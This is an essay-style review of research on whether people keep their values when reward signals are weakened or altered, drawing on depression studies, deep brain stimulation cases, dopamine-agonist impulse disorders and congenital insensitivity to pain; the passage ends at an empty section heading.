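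Valton and colleagues improved on the design by scaling the effort to each person's strength and recruiting only people who were not on medication. They used a version of the apple-picking task from the Parkinson's research, in which participants accepted or refused 80 offers of 3 to 12 apples for squeezing a handle. As a combined group, the 41 depressed people and 46 people who had recovered from depression accepted fewer offers than the 93 people who had never had it, by 0.38 of a standard deviation.

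The depressed and recovered groups were less willing to accept offers overall, but had normal sensitivity to both reward and effort. An extra apple increased their willingness as much as anyone else's, so they apparently still valued the reward. Valton and colleagues suggest that these participants may have doubted they could manage the squeeze, although they succeeded as often as the others.

This result is fairly fragile, because the currently depressed group differed significantly from healthy people with a depressed close relative, but not from healthy people without one. In *Computational Phenotyping of Effort-Based Decision Making in Unmedicated Adults With Remitted Depression* (2025), Kuhn, Palermo and colleagues also found, in a group of 40, that people were less willing to make an effort after recovery. Unlike Valton's team, they found that these people were more sensitive than usual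 to high rewards.

### Learning from reward

Diego Pizzagalli's reward-bias task tests whether reward changes people's choices when they haven't been told that one choice pays more often. A cartoon face appears on a screen with a mouth either 11.5 or 13 millimetres long, shown for a tenth of a second, and the person says whether the mouth was short or long. Correct answers earn money 75 per cent of the time for one length and 30 per cent of the time for the other. Someone unsure of what they saw will earn the most by guessing the length that pays more often, and healthy people gradually come to do this. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reports that Pizzagalli's first study found this bias both in people with many depressive symptoms and in people with few, but that it grew over the session only in those with few.

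A weak bias could mean that the money matters less to the person or that they learn more slowly. Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013), in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning*, tried to separate these by adding one term, ρ, to the rule for updating stored value:

error = ρ × r − V

Here r is 1 if the person gets the money and 0 if not, and ρ is how much the money is worth to them. If ρ is 10 and the person always answers correctly, the stored value of the better-paid answer settles at around 7.5 and that of the other at around 3, a gap of 4.5. Halving ρ shrinks the gap to 2.25, and it stays there however long the person plays. If the learning rate, α, is halved instead, the gap still reaches 4.5 but takes roughly twice as long.

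Huys and colleagues fitted this kind of model to 392 sessions with 313 people. Those with higher anhedonia scores tended to have a lower ρ, while their learning rates showed no reliable difference. A small dose of pramipexole, by contrast, mainly slowed learning. Pramipexole acts on dopamine receptors, and researchers think low doses reduce the bursts of dopamine that follow a surprise. Depression therefore did not look like a simple weakening of dopamine's teaching signal.

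The two parameters are hard to tell apart, however, because a low ρ and a low α can produce similar choices. The analysis gave strong evidence that any difference between depressed and healthy groups was in ρ rather than α, but no strong evidence that the groups differed in either. Later work has not settled the question. *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change* (2021) found instead that depressed people with more anhedonia learned more slowly and were, if anything, more sensitive to outcomes. In *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* (2026), anhedonic traits did not make people worse at finding out which of three options paid best.

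Brain imaging findings also conflict. *Impaired reward prediction error encoding and striatal-midbrain connectivity in depression* (Kumar, Goer and colleagues, 2018) compared 25 unmedicated patients with 26 healthy people and found weaker prediction-error signals in the patients during learning. *Neural activity and fundamental learning, motivated by monetary loss and reward* (2018) found learning intact in mild to moderate depression.

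In *Association of Neural and Emotional Impacts of Reward Prediction Errors*, Rutledge, Moutoussis and colleagues (2017) scanned 32 depressed and 20 healthy people as they chose between lotteries with known odds, so the task required no learning. Both groups picked the better lottery about 97 per cent of the time. The ventral striatum responded to better- and worse-than-expected results as strongly in the depressed group as in the healthy one.

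In a second task, people gambled and periodically rated how happy they were at that moment. Among 74 people in the laboratory, a surprise win lifted depressed people's mood as much as healthy people's. Among 1,833 people who played on their phones, surprises affected mood very slightly more in those with worse symptoms. Depressed people had a lower baseline mood, around which it rose and fell. The laboratory study left out the most severe cases, and most of the scanned patients were on antidepressants. Even so, moderately depressed people evidently still register when things go better than expected, and it cheers them up for a while.

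Halahakoon, Kieslich and colleagues pooled 48 behavioural studies, with 3,154 people in all, in *Reward-Processing Behavior in Depressed Participants Relative to Healthy Volunteers* (2020). The table gives the average impairment in depressed people, in standard deviations.

| What the tasks measure | Studies | Impairment | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring the better-paid answer when unsure | 6 | 0.64 | 0.27 to 1.02 |
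| Learning from reward | 20 | 0.35 | 0.12 to 0.59 |
| Weighing known rewards against risks and costs | 9 | 0.31 | 0.15 to 0.47 |
| Speeding up for a reward | 12 | 0.08 | −0.14 to 0.31 |

The overall impairment was 0.35 standard deviations, which puts the average depressed person below about 64 per cent of healthy people. The true figure may be smaller, because some studies with weak results seem to have gone unpublished. The studies averaged 33 people per group, but reliably detecting a difference this size takes 133. In the 18 studies that reported anhedonia scores, groups with more anhedonia did not do noticeably worse.

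In most depressed people, reward signalling is probably somewhat reduced but far from absent. If their values survive, that is evidence only that values can persist through a partial loss of reward signalling.

### Goals that still matter but seem out of reach

In *Depressed people are not less motivated by personal goals* (2011), Dickson, Moberly and Kinderman gave 23 depressed people and 26 people who had never been depressed 90 seconds to complete the phrase "In the future it will be important for me to". Participants had another 90 seconds to list things they wanted to avoid, then rated the importance of each goal from 1 to 7. The depressed group listed about as many goals of each kind as the other group and rated them as just as important, although the researchers had expected them to list fewer things to aim for and more to avoid.

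The depressed people did think they were less likely to get what they wanted and had less control over whether they got it. When asked to explain why they would or wouldn't reach their main goals, healthy people gave more reasons for success than for failure, while depressed people gave about as many of each.

Two later studies qualify this. *Reduced Specificity of Personal Goals and Explanations for Goal Attainment* (Dickson and Moberly, 2013) found that depressed people listed as many goals as others but described them more vaguely, as if writing "get fit" instead of "swim on Tuesdays". *Goal Fluency, Pessimism and Disengagement in Depression* (Dickson, Moberly and colleagues, 2016) compared 42 depressed and 51 healthy participants. In this study, the depressed group did list fewer things to aim for (5.2 against 7.2). They rated those goals just as important (7.7 out of 9 against 7.4) but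 less likely to happen (6.2 against 7.3).

The importance ratings are weaker evidence of persisting values than they seem. The instructions asked for things that would be important, so participants had little reason to list a goal and then rate it low. Even if depression had eliminated a person's weaker goals, the remaining ones would still get high ratings. The two missing goals in the 2016 study could be ones that people had stopped caring about, or ones they no longer thought worth listing because they expected to fail.

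Low expectations can easily be mistaken for lost value. Suppose that a person's motivation to pursue a goal is its value times the chance of success, minus the effort required. A man values making peace with his sister at 10, and the effort of phoning her is 3. If he thinks he has an 80 per cent chance of success, his motivation is 8 − 3 = 5, and he phones. If depression cuts his estimate to 20 per cent, his motivation is 2 − 3 = −1, and he doesn't. His brother barely cares about making peace with her and values it at 2. With an estimate of 80 per cent, his motivation is 1.6 − 3 = −1.4, so he doesn't phone either. Someone could tell the two cases apart by assuring both men that their sister longs to hear from them. If that raises both estimates to 95 per cent, the depressed brother phones and the other still doesn't.

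A student called Donna in *Exploring Goal Flexibility and Mental Health in University Students* (2026) seems to be in the first brother's position. When her mood was low, she wouldn't start an assignment because she was convinced that she couldn't finish it and that trying would make things worse.

The stored value in learning theory, V, also combines how good a reward is with how likely it is. A V of 5 can stand for a guaranteed reward of 5 or a 50% chance of a reward of 10. When a depressed person's V for something falls, that thing may seem less good to them, or only less likely. A fall in V is therefore weaker evidence of reduced caring than the maintenance claim needs.

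One result from 2016 is harder to reconcile with intact values. The depressed group said they found it easier than healthy people did to give up on unattainable goals (11.1 against 8.9, on a scale from 4 to 20), but harder to take up new ones (17.4 against 21.6, on a scale from 6 to 30). Some theorists expect depressed people to find letting go harder, because they get stuck in "painful engagement" with goals they no longer expect to reach. The difficulty with new goals fits the origin claim, that reward is needed to acquire values. The readiness to let go might reflect low expectations again, or a weaker attachment to the goals. The questions were about goals in general, so the answers can't show whether people would easily give up the ones they had just called important.

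### Damage to the globus pallidus

According to *Can they Feel?*, the ventral pallidum, at the base of the globus pallidus, is the only pleasure hotspot in rodents where damage abolishes normal liking. Studying people with pallidal damage might therefore show how losing pleasure affects values.

*Anhedonia After a Selective Bilateral Lesion of the Globus Pallidus* (Miller et al., 2006) describes Mr. A, a 34-year-old man who had been using cocaine daily and Ecstasy several days a week. An overdose deprived his brain of oxygen and left small lesions in the globus pallidus on both sides. Afterwards his drug cravings disappeared. He occasionally drank wine with dinner but said that alcohol no longer gave him any pleasure, and he enjoyed company less. His attention, memory and planning tested normal. He was also severely depressed, felt guilty and hopeless, and sought help at a clinic a year later.

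Mr. A stopped craving drugs when he lost his pleasure, much as a strict constitution claim would predict. But a craving is an urge he may never have endorsed. His guilt suggests that he still held himself to some standard, and he still wanted to get better. The case is hard to interpret, though, because he had been depressed before, had abruptly stopped taking several drugs, and had his pleasure measured only by self-report. It is also unclear whether his lesions were in the part of the pallidum that matters most for liking in rodents.

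PJ, a 44-year-old man with similar damage, had lost interest in things and said he was unable to "feel". In *Emotional and Motivational Changes After Bilateral Lesions of the Globus Pallidus* (Vijayaraghavan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2008), he and 30 healthy men viewed pictures that they could keep on the screen or dismiss by pressing keys. PJ's ratings of how much he liked and wanted the pleasant pictures were normal, yet he either made no effort to keep them on the screen or cut them short.

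PJ's ratings don't necessarily contradict Mr. A's account, because PJ was judging pictures and Mr. A was describing his life. A person can recognise that a picture of a good meal is pleasant without feeling any pleasure, so PJ may have based his ratings on knowledge. If he did enjoy the pictures, his drive was impaired, like that of KD, whose apathy Adam and colleagues reversed with dopamine drugs.

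Damage nearby can also change liking. *A selective role for right insula–basal ganglia circuits in appetitive stimulus processing* (Vijayaraghavan, Adolphs and colleagues, 2013) reports a similar task with five people who had damage to the right basal ganglia or the neighbouring right insula. They rated pleasant pictures lower than healthy people did and cut short 43 per cent of them, compared with 6 per cent for healthy people. They worked about as hard at the keys as anyone else, so they seem to have had different preferences rather than less drive. This evidence is tentative because only five people with such damage were tested.

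### The argument from distress

A depressed mother might tell her doctor, in tears, that she feels nothing when her children hug her. A natural reply is that she must still love them, or she wouldn't be crying about it. By contrast, a man who has lost his taste for sweets may hardly notice.

The tears could have other causes. Depression lowers baseline mood regardless of recent events, so she might be miserable about everything. She might miss pleasure itself, with little concern for its source. Or she might feel guilty because she thinks a mother ought to enjoy her children. In the student interviews, low mood reduced people's motivation but not their sense of obligation, and this conflict was itself distressing.

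Two imaginary pills would help to show whether a depressed mother who has lost her feelings for her children only misses the pleasure, only wants relief from her distress, or still values her bond with them. The first pill gives her all the pleasure she used to get from her children, but from watching television, so she would be happy with it if she only missed pleasure. The second takes away her distress but leaves her feeling nothing for them, so she would take it if she only wanted relief. If she refuses both and asks for her old feelings back, she is giving up comfort for the sake of the bond, which is strong evidence that she values it. Guilt could still explain the refusal, but it is hard to see why she would feel guilty about failing her children if they didn't matter to her at all. Real treatments don't offer this choice, because an effective drug or electrode tends to relieve the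 misery and restore the pleasure together.

A defender of the reward view can accept all this and reply that distress is itself a negative reward signal, and that negative signals often survive in depression. On Wentworth and Lorell's account, the mother's tears would be new evidence of what she values. Her case would then count against the idea that valuing something consists in enjoying it, but it would not show whether she could still value her children without any reward signals, positive or negative.

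If the distress is only a prediction error, though, it should wear off, as the café customer's disappointment did with repeated visits. A mother who hugs her children every day should be much less disappointed within weeks. If she is still just as upset after six months, she is probably comparing her feelings with a standard that repeated disappointment has not lowered. A very slow learning rate could also make the disappointment last, so a researcher would need to measure her learning rate too.

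Another reply is that she may be reciting an old self-image, after years of calling herself a devoted mother. The vague goals in the 2013 study fit this idea, because a general description is easier to repeat by rote than a detailed plan. But people who were merely reciting would presumably repeat their old confidence too, and the depressed people in these studies had lowered their estimates of success and control but not of importance. Some may still have found it easier to admit to pessimism than to indifference.

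Some patients are not distressed, so the argument from distress doesn't apply to them. PJ was unconcerned about his condition, and a depressed person may say calmly that they no longer care about their work. Asking such patients again after they recover would only partly show whether their values had persisted. If they came to care again slowly, as they had good experiences, that would suggest that their stored values had faded and had to be relearned. If they cared again as soon as their mood lifted, they might have valued their work throughout without feeling it, but the strict constitution claim also predicts an immediate return.

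## Brain stimulation and dopamine drugs

Depression usually lifts over weeks, so it is hard to tell whether patients regain their old interests at once or have to relearn them. Deep brain stimulation allows a faster test. Surgeons place thin electrodes in a chosen part of the brain and connect them to a stimulator under the skin of the chest. Doctors can then turn the current on, ask what the patient wants, and turn it off again. Drugs that act on dopamine allow the same comparison, but more slowly.

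Both treatments alter reward signals without removing them, so they can also show whether altered signals give people different values. An interest that appears during treatment is a restored value only if the person cared about it before the illness. It is a new value only if the person did not care about it before and now endorses it on reflection. A new desire that the person disowns is an urge. Even if they endorse it, they might stop doing so once their reward signals return to normal.

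### What the electrodes do

Surgeons treating Parkinson's disease with brain stimulation often target the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure in the same circuits as the striatum. Stimulating it can improve movement about as much as dopamine drugs do at their best, according to *Treatment of Apathy in Parkinson’s Disease and Implications for Underlying Pathophysiology*. But the parts of the nucleus involved in movement, thinking and emotion are very close together. *Mood Effects After Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* reports that stimulation can cause mania, probably when the current reaches the part involved in emotion, and that doctors can reverse it by changing the settings.

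To treat severe depression, Mayberg, Lozano and colleagues (2005) stimulated the subcallosal cingulate, a patch of cortex low in the middle of the frontal lobes. It connects to regions that control sleep, appetite and sex drive, and to others involved in learning and reward. It is overactive in people whose depression resists treatment, and its activity falls when drugs or psychotherapy work. When the current came on, some patients described a sudden calm or the lifting of a void. These descriptions sound more like relief from something bad than like a reward.

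A current seems most likely to act as a reward in the nucleus accumbens. Schlaepfer, Cohen and colleagues (2008), in *Deep Brain Stimulation to Reward Circuitry Alleviates Anhedonia in Refractory Major Depression*, put electrodes there in three people whose depression had not responded to drugs, psychotherapy or electroconvulsive therapy. On a scale of euphoria from 0 to 16, all three scored 0 whether the current was on or off, and none could tell when it was on. After a week, scans showed more activity in the accumbens, the amygdala and parts of the frontal cortex, and less in the caudate and other frontal areas, so the current had apparently changed how a whole network worked.

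The stimulation also lacked the timing of a reward signal, because the stimulator sent 145 pulses a second whatever the patient was doing. Suppose this added 2 units of reward to everything. Eating a pastry would go from 10 to 12 and staring at the wall from 0 to 2, but the gap would still be 10, so the patient would have no new reason to prefer one thing to another.

### Interests that returned within a minute

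About a minute after the doctors turned on the current, one of Schlaepfer's patients said he noticed no change, but remarked that he was in Cologne, had never visited its cathedral, and planned to go. He went the day after the operation. A 66-year-old woman also noticed no change in her depression, but said she would like to take up bowling again, a favourite pastime of hers twelve years earlier, because it "would be quite pleasurable".

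The bowling is a better example of something restored than the man's plan, which could have been ordinary curiosity about a place he had never cared about before. The paper dates the bowling to before the woman's depression began, but also says that she first fell ill at 21, so she may have bowled between episodes.

One minute is too short for the woman to have relearned that she liked bowling, so she must have kept some memory of its appeal. The current carried no information about bowling, so it at most made the remembered activity attractive to her. This holds even if, as a defender of the strict constitution claim could reply, she did not value bowling until the current came on.

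This is weak evidence, since patients may also make such remarks without any current, and a patient recovering from brain surgery in Cologne might well want to see the cathedral anyway. The depression scores are somewhat better evidence that the current had an effect. They averaged 33.7 before treatment, 24.7 after a blinded week with the current on and 29.3 after a blinded week with it off. Two patients got so much worse without the current that the doctors ended the blinded "off" period early. However, none of the individual questions about interest and feeling showed a significant change, so the evidence for returning interests comes from what the patients said and did.

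The same group then treated ten patients (Bewernick, Hurlemann and colleagues, 2010, *Nucleus Accumbens Deep Brain Stimulation Decreases Ratings of Depression and Anxiety*). After a year, roughly half had improved substantially and about one in ten had recovered, according to a 2025 review, *The Targets of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Treatment of Treatment‐Resistant Depression*. Holtzheimer and colleagues (2017) ran a larger controlled trial of the subcallosal target in 90 people. After six months, 20 per cent of those receiving current had improved substantially, compared with 17 per cent of those whose stimulators were off. Hope and medical attention may therefore explain a good part of the improvement in the small studies.

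### A taste for Johnny Cash

*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a Dutch patient, Mr. B., who had had obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. He received deep brain stimulation of the nucleus accumbens, and later behavioural therapy, and his symptoms went from extremely severe to mild within six months. He felt so confident that he called himself "Mr. B. II".

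Music had never mattered much to Mr. B. For decades his favourite band had been the Rolling Stones, and he also liked the Beatles and Dutch-language songs. About half a year after the operation, he heard Johnny Cash's "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Cash's CDs and DVDs, and for years he listened to almost nothing else. But whenever his stimulators ran down, he ignored Cash and played his old favourites.

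Mr. B.'s old taste in music survived years of neglect, as learning theory predicts for things a person has stopped trying. Stored value has a harder time explaining why his new taste for Cash disappeared. After years of enjoyment, the stored value of a Cash song should have been high and stayed high until he played one without the current and found it disappointing. Mr. B. resembles the rats that approached a salt lever as soon as their bodies ran short of salt. His brain may have calculated a song's appeal as he considered it, and the current changed the result. Alternatively, he may have formed his attachment to Cash in one brain state and been unable to retrieve it in another.

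Of these cases, Mr. B.'s enthusiasm for Cash comes closest to a new attachment that the person endorsed. It doesn't look like a disowned urge, since he wasn't anxious before listening or uncomfortable when he couldn't, and the songs made him feel like the hero of a film. But the case report doesn't record whether he missed Cash, or found the whole thing odd, when the stimulators were off. No one played him the songs without telling him whether the stimulators were on, either. His anxiety may have returned when they ran down, and that may have put him off the music. A change in musical taste is also fairly small, and Mr. B. had never cared much about music before.

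### When patients control the current

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with chronic pain who also felt erotic sensations when current ran through an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. She could adjust the current herself, so the pleasure followed directly from her own action. This made the stimulation much more like an ordinary reward than the constant current in Schlaepfer's patients.

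Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case history at length. At her worst, the woman stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed an ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial and tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged others to limit her access to the stimulator, but each time she soon demanded it back.

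Her pleas suggest that the urge had not replaced everything else she cared about. If the current had replaced her values, she would have had no reason to ask for less of it. One reason to give her pleas more weight than her demands is that the pleas went against a very strong urge. However, heavy use also brought on attacks of anxiety, so she may have wanted relief from those more than she wanted her family life back.

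Even when people stimulate their own brains, they aren't always seeking pleasure. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* (1963), the psychiatrist Robert Heath reported that patients who could trigger their own electrodes would press at a high rate for other reasons. One man kept pressing because the current made him feel that he was about to recall a memory, though he never quite did. Anyone judging by how often he pressed would have been badly mistaken about what he enjoyed, and probably about what he valued.

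Heath also tried to create a new desire. In 1972 he used electrodes to produce pleasure in a young gay man with a history of suicidal depression, to see whether this would lead him to have sex with a female prostitute. It did, and Heath counted this as a success. The experiment is notorious as an attempt at conversion therapy, and it is very poor evidence. One sexual encounter arranged by his doctors shows little about whom the man desired and nothing about what he would have endorsed.

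### Choosing between mania and immobility

*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens, Visser-Vandewalle and colleagues, 2004) describes a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease whose subthalamic electrodes had been in place for three years. The current let him move but made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas and ran up serious debts. When doctors adjusted the current, his mood and judgement returned to normal, but he could not leave his bed. They found no setting that avoided both problems.

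The doctors asked him to decide while the stimulation was off, because they judged him competent only then. He chose to have it on, knowing he would have to live in a psychiatric ward. They had him legally committed, as he wished.

His insight returned as soon as the doctors changed the settings, so the mania had evidently not destroyed his ordinary judgement. His choice is harder to interpret. He may have hated his manic schemes but put up with them so that he could walk and wash himself, or he may have remembered mania as enjoyable. The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer suggested that he could have felt authentic with the current on and alienated with it off. A 2026 paper, *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, calls this speculation because it comes from Kraemer's interpretation rather than anything the patient said.

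Even if his personality had changed, that would not necessarily have been bad for him. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, point out that divorce or the death of a partner also forces people to revise their idea of who they are. They think it matters more whether patients experience such a change as disruptive or liberating. This is a good question, but a manic patient may describe almost any change as liberating, so the answer is more reliable if the patient repeats it with the stimulation off.

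### Gambling, buying and sex on dopamine drugs

Dopamine agonists are drugs that act directly on dopamine receptors. Some people with Parkinson's disease who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. The largest survey, which Weintraub and colleagues published in full in 2010, covered 3,090 patients. The medical news site MDedge reported early results in which 17 per cent of patients on agonists had at least one of these disorders when surveyed, compared with 7 per cent of patients not on them.

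Many more patients have such a disorder at some point. *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* (Corvol and colleagues, 2018) put the figure at about 46 per cent over five years. It linked both higher doses and longer use of agonists to greater risk, but found no comparably strong link for L-dopa. Recent figures from single samples vary with the method. In *Uric Acid and Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (2025), 24 per cent of 172 Polish patients had a disorder. In *Prevalence and clinical characteristics of impulse control disorder* (2026), 47 per cent of 90 Brazilian patients had symptoms on a screening questionnaire, which also catches milder problems.

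Learning theory can explain the gambling if agonists fill in the dips in dopamine that follow bad news, as Parkinson's medication may do in learning tasks. A bet that loses 1 unit nine times out of ten and wins 8 units otherwise loses 0.1 units on average, and the value a healthy person learns for it settles at −0.1. If the drug halves the negative prediction errors, the learned value settles at about 0.6, so the losing bet seems worth making.

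Corvol and colleagues found that the disorders gradually went away after patients stopped taking agonists. *Prognosis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* reports that 54 per cent of 78 affected patients still had a disorder an average of 4.4 years later. Reducing treatment can make stiffness and slowness worse, and doctors had chosen to stop the agonist in only about a fifth of these patients, so the result is weak evidence that the urges outlast the drug.

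A gradual recovery roughly fits the idea that value is stored, since each losing bet would now lower the inflated value a little. Someone who gave up gambling altogether might still feel the urge years later, like the café customer who never went back. However, doctors usually reduce these drugs in steps, which could also explain why the urges fade slowly.

The total amount of dopamine stimulation can't fully explain impulse control disorders. Desjardins, Dias Bastos and colleagues (2025) report in *Subcutaneous Apomorphine Infusion Initiation Is Associated with Impulse Control Disorder Attenuation* that these disorders became milder when patients started a continuous infusion of apomorphine, itself a dopamine agonist. A steady supply may do less harm than repeated peaks, or the patients may have been able to cut down on other drugs.

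Researchers have counted these urges far more often than they have asked patients whether they endorse them. *True vignettes*, a 2026 collection of clinical anecdotes, includes a woman on a dopamine agonist who developed a fairly mild interest in vacuum cleaners. She bought one because she needed it, a second to avoid carrying the first upstairs, one for her son, and a small handheld one. She could give a reason for nearly every purchase, yet she found the interest bizarre. She had stopped buying vacuum cleaners but still looked at them whenever she went to the department store.

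Another patient, whom his doctors describe as kind and wholesome, began paying professional cuddlers for nonsexual hugs. His case suggests that character still influences what people do about an urge, though one anecdote can't show how often this happens.

*Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* (2026) notes that few patients mention impulse control problems unless asked. Their silence is difficult to interpret. Some may be ashamed, which would suggest that they reject the urge. Others may see nothing wrong with what they are doing.

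The way doctors define these disorders also hides cases in which patients endorse the change. A German guideline, *Diagnostics and treatment of impulse control disorders, psychosis and delirium*, defines them as a failure to resist an impulse that harms the patient or others. A man who took up painting on a dopamine agonist and was glad of it would not meet that definition. He would most likely be counted under "hobbyism", an excessive devotion to a hobby, which 15 per cent of patients reported in a European survey, *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*. Some of them may have acquired a hobby they value. To find out, researchers would have to ask them both while they are on the drug and after they stop taking it.

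### Apathy when the drugs are cut

Subthalamic stimulation replaces much of the effect of dopamine drugs on movement, so doctors usually reduce the drugs soon after surgery. *The effect of deep brain stimulation on the non-motor symptoms* reports that Thobois and colleagues (2010) followed 63 patients after a rapid reduction, and that 34 became apathetic. These patients could move better than before but had less drive to do anything.

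The apathy appeared after 4.7 months on average. If low dopamine had only weakened the effect of what the patients had learned, their drive should have fallen within days or weeks. A delay of months looks more like the slow fading that the maintenance claim predicts. But the brain may take months to adjust to losing a drug, and doctors keep changing the stimulation current during that time.

In a later trial, Thobois and colleagues (2013) gave apathetic patients either piribedil, a dopamine agonist, or a placebo for 12 weeks. Apathy scores fell by about a third on the drug and by about 3 per cent on the placebo, so dopamine does seem to affect apathy. The trial can't show whether the patients' old interests had persisted while they were apathetic, because 12 weeks is long enough for people to relearn what they enjoy.

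Reducing the drugs is probably not the only cause of apathy after stimulation. *Treatment of Apathy in Parkinson's Disease* describes a meta-analysis in which apathy rose after subthalamic stimulation regardless of how far doctors had cut the drugs. Electrode position may contribute, but the evidence conflicts. *Apathy following Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation of Subthalamic Nucleus in Parkinson's Disease* cites a study in which electrodes were lower and nearer the midline in apathetic patients than in others, whereas the other review links worse apathy to electrodes placed higher and further from the midline.

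### Does stimulation change personality?

Ethicists have written a great deal about whether deep brain stimulation turns patients into different people. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found very few first-hand studies behind the claim that it does. Much of the debate relied on a few striking cases, and writers cited one another's speculation. Gilbert and colleagues did not rule out such changes, and they called for better ways to measure them.

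Snoek, de Haan, Schermer and Horstkötter replied that Gilbert's team had not shown the worry to be a bubble. They thought the review mainly showed how hard it is to research a question that several disciplines study in different ways. Interviews do suggest that some people change after stimulation. Schüpbach and colleagues (2006) interviewed 29 people with Parkinson's disease before and after surgery. Afterwards, their movement had improved, but many had trouble with their marriages, their work or their sense of who they were. De Haan and colleagues interviewed 18 people who had received stimulation for obsessive-compulsive disorder, and some said they had become more themselves.

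Both sides can be right if most patients change little or not at all and a few change dramatically. Interviews are good at finding those few but can't show how common they are. It is also hard to attribute a failing marriage to the stimulation itself, because a patient who suddenly needs much less care has a different relationship with the spouse who used to provide it.

Cynthia Kubu and colleagues have tried to measure changes that patients would mind. A standard personality questionnaire might show that someone has become more outgoing, which could be welcome, but miss that they have lost the patience they were proud of. In a study by Merner, Kubu and colleagues (2024), about 50 people with Parkinson's disease named the personal characteristics they most feared losing, then rated how fully they showed each one before surgery and again six and twelve months later. On average the ratings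 did not fall, and if anything they rose.

This is the best group evidence that people keep the traits they prize under ordinary treatment. It is stronger evidence than any single case would be against the idea that stimulation routinely changes who people are. It is less direct evidence about values, because a person can stay patient with their children while caring less about being patient. Someone whose standards had slipped might also give themselves the same score despite being less patient.

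## Signals missing from birth compared with damage in adulthood

Nearly everyone described so far had years of working reward signals before illness, injury or treatment changed those signals. If their values survived, those years could be the reason. The origin claim holds that people need reward to acquire values but not to keep them. If that is right, losing reward signals early in life should harm a person's values more than losing them in adulthood.

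A value can have more than one source, which complicates the test. A girl who can't feel burns may still learn to fear the stove from her mother's alarm. If she grows up careful, she may have learned it through reward signals other than pain.

### People born unable to feel pain

People born unable to feel pain lack one of the strongest negative reward signals. *An SCN9A channelopathy causes congenital inability to experience pain* (Cox, Reimann and colleagues, 2006) describes six such children, aged 4 to 14, from three families in northern Pakistan. Each had inherited two broken copies of a gene that pain-sensing neurons probably need to fire. The children could feel touch, pressure and tickling, and tell hot food from cold. They felt a doctor squeeze their Achilles tendons but didn't find it unpleasant.

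All six had bitten their lips or tongues badly before about age four, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. Most had also broken bones or developed bone infections that nobody noticed until the child limped or stopped using a limb. The researchers had first heard of the condition through a ten-year-old boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as street theatre. He died just before his fourteenth birthday, after jumping off the roof of a house.

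Children born without pain can learn some of what it would have taught them from other people. In *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Overview* (2018), Schon, Parker and Woods advise parents to check young children every day for injuries and to teach them about their condition. UF Health's *UF scientists find genetic clues about pain insensitivity* describes an American girl, Ashlyn, whose parents taught her to check her own body for injuries. At 13, according to a profile excerpted by Longreads, she dropped a spoon into boiling water and reached in for it without thinking. Then she looked at her hand under a light, ran cold water over it and called her mother. She evidently cared about her hand and knew that boiling water could damage it, but she had no instant aversion to stop her from reaching in.

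An adult can also come to fear harm that she has never felt. *Congenital absence of touch does not preclude normal cognitive and socioemotional development* (Mason, Reder and colleagues, 2024) describes Kim, a 45-year-old woman who has never felt touch, temperature or pain on her skin. In a school cookery class she held a pizza pan straight from the oven and discovered the burn only hours later, when she saw the blisters. She now worries about illnesses she might not feel, such as a burst appendix. Her anxiety is high enough to count as a mild clinical problem, but Mason and colleagues regard it as sensible vigilance. Kim values her health, although she can't have learned to do so from pain in her skin.

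Not everyone with the condition becomes so careful. Schon and colleagues note that few males with it are older than 20, and they link this to risk-taking, picking fights and extreme sports. These young men may never have come to value their safety, or they may value it as much as anyone and lack only the pain that makes other people stop. They may also have judged, partly correctly, that a broken arm is less bad for someone it doesn't hurt. The warning is about males, which suggests that missing pain isn't enough by itself to produce recklessness.

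Injuries in children born unable to feel pain are also poor evidence of a missing value, because pain warns people of harm as well as teaching them to avoid it. Leprosy can destroy feeling in parts of the body long after childhood, and people who lose feeling this way also injure themselves without noticing. They learned to look after themselves when they could still feel pain, but they no longer get the warning.

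It would be useful to compare people born without pain with adults who still feel it but have stopped minding it, but such adults are hard to find. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* (Feinstein, Khalsa and colleagues, 2015) describes a patient who still experienced pain as an emotion despite losing much of three brain regions that researchers had thought important for that.

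Concern for other people's pain is closer to a moral value than self-protection is. In *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006), Danziger and colleagues asked people with congenital insensitivity to pain to judge how much pain others were in. The patients rated written or spoken descriptions of painful situations much as healthy people did, and they were about as ready to see pain in a face. When they watched videos of painful events without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, their ratings were lower and more varied than those of healthy people, and they found the videos less upsetting. The patients' ratings of pain depended strongly on how empathetic they were in general, but healthy people's ratings did not.

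Danziger, Faillenot and Peyron followed this with a brain-imaging study in 2009. Cognition and Culture's *Is resonance the cement of society?* quotes their finding that the patients had normal responses in the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex, two regions that respond when healthy people watch someone in pain. A summary by the British Psychological Society adds that more empathetic patients had stronger responses in midline areas involved in taking another person's perspective. The normal responses don't show that the patients shared the victims' pain, because the insula and cingulate may respond to anything important, as *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* points out.

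These patients seem to care about others' suffering even though they have never felt pain. They have presumably known fear, grief and embarrassment, so they know what suffering is. When they underestimate an injury, the simplest explanation is that they don't know how much it hurts, and they can be mistaken about that without caring any less.

### Attachment without the usual signals

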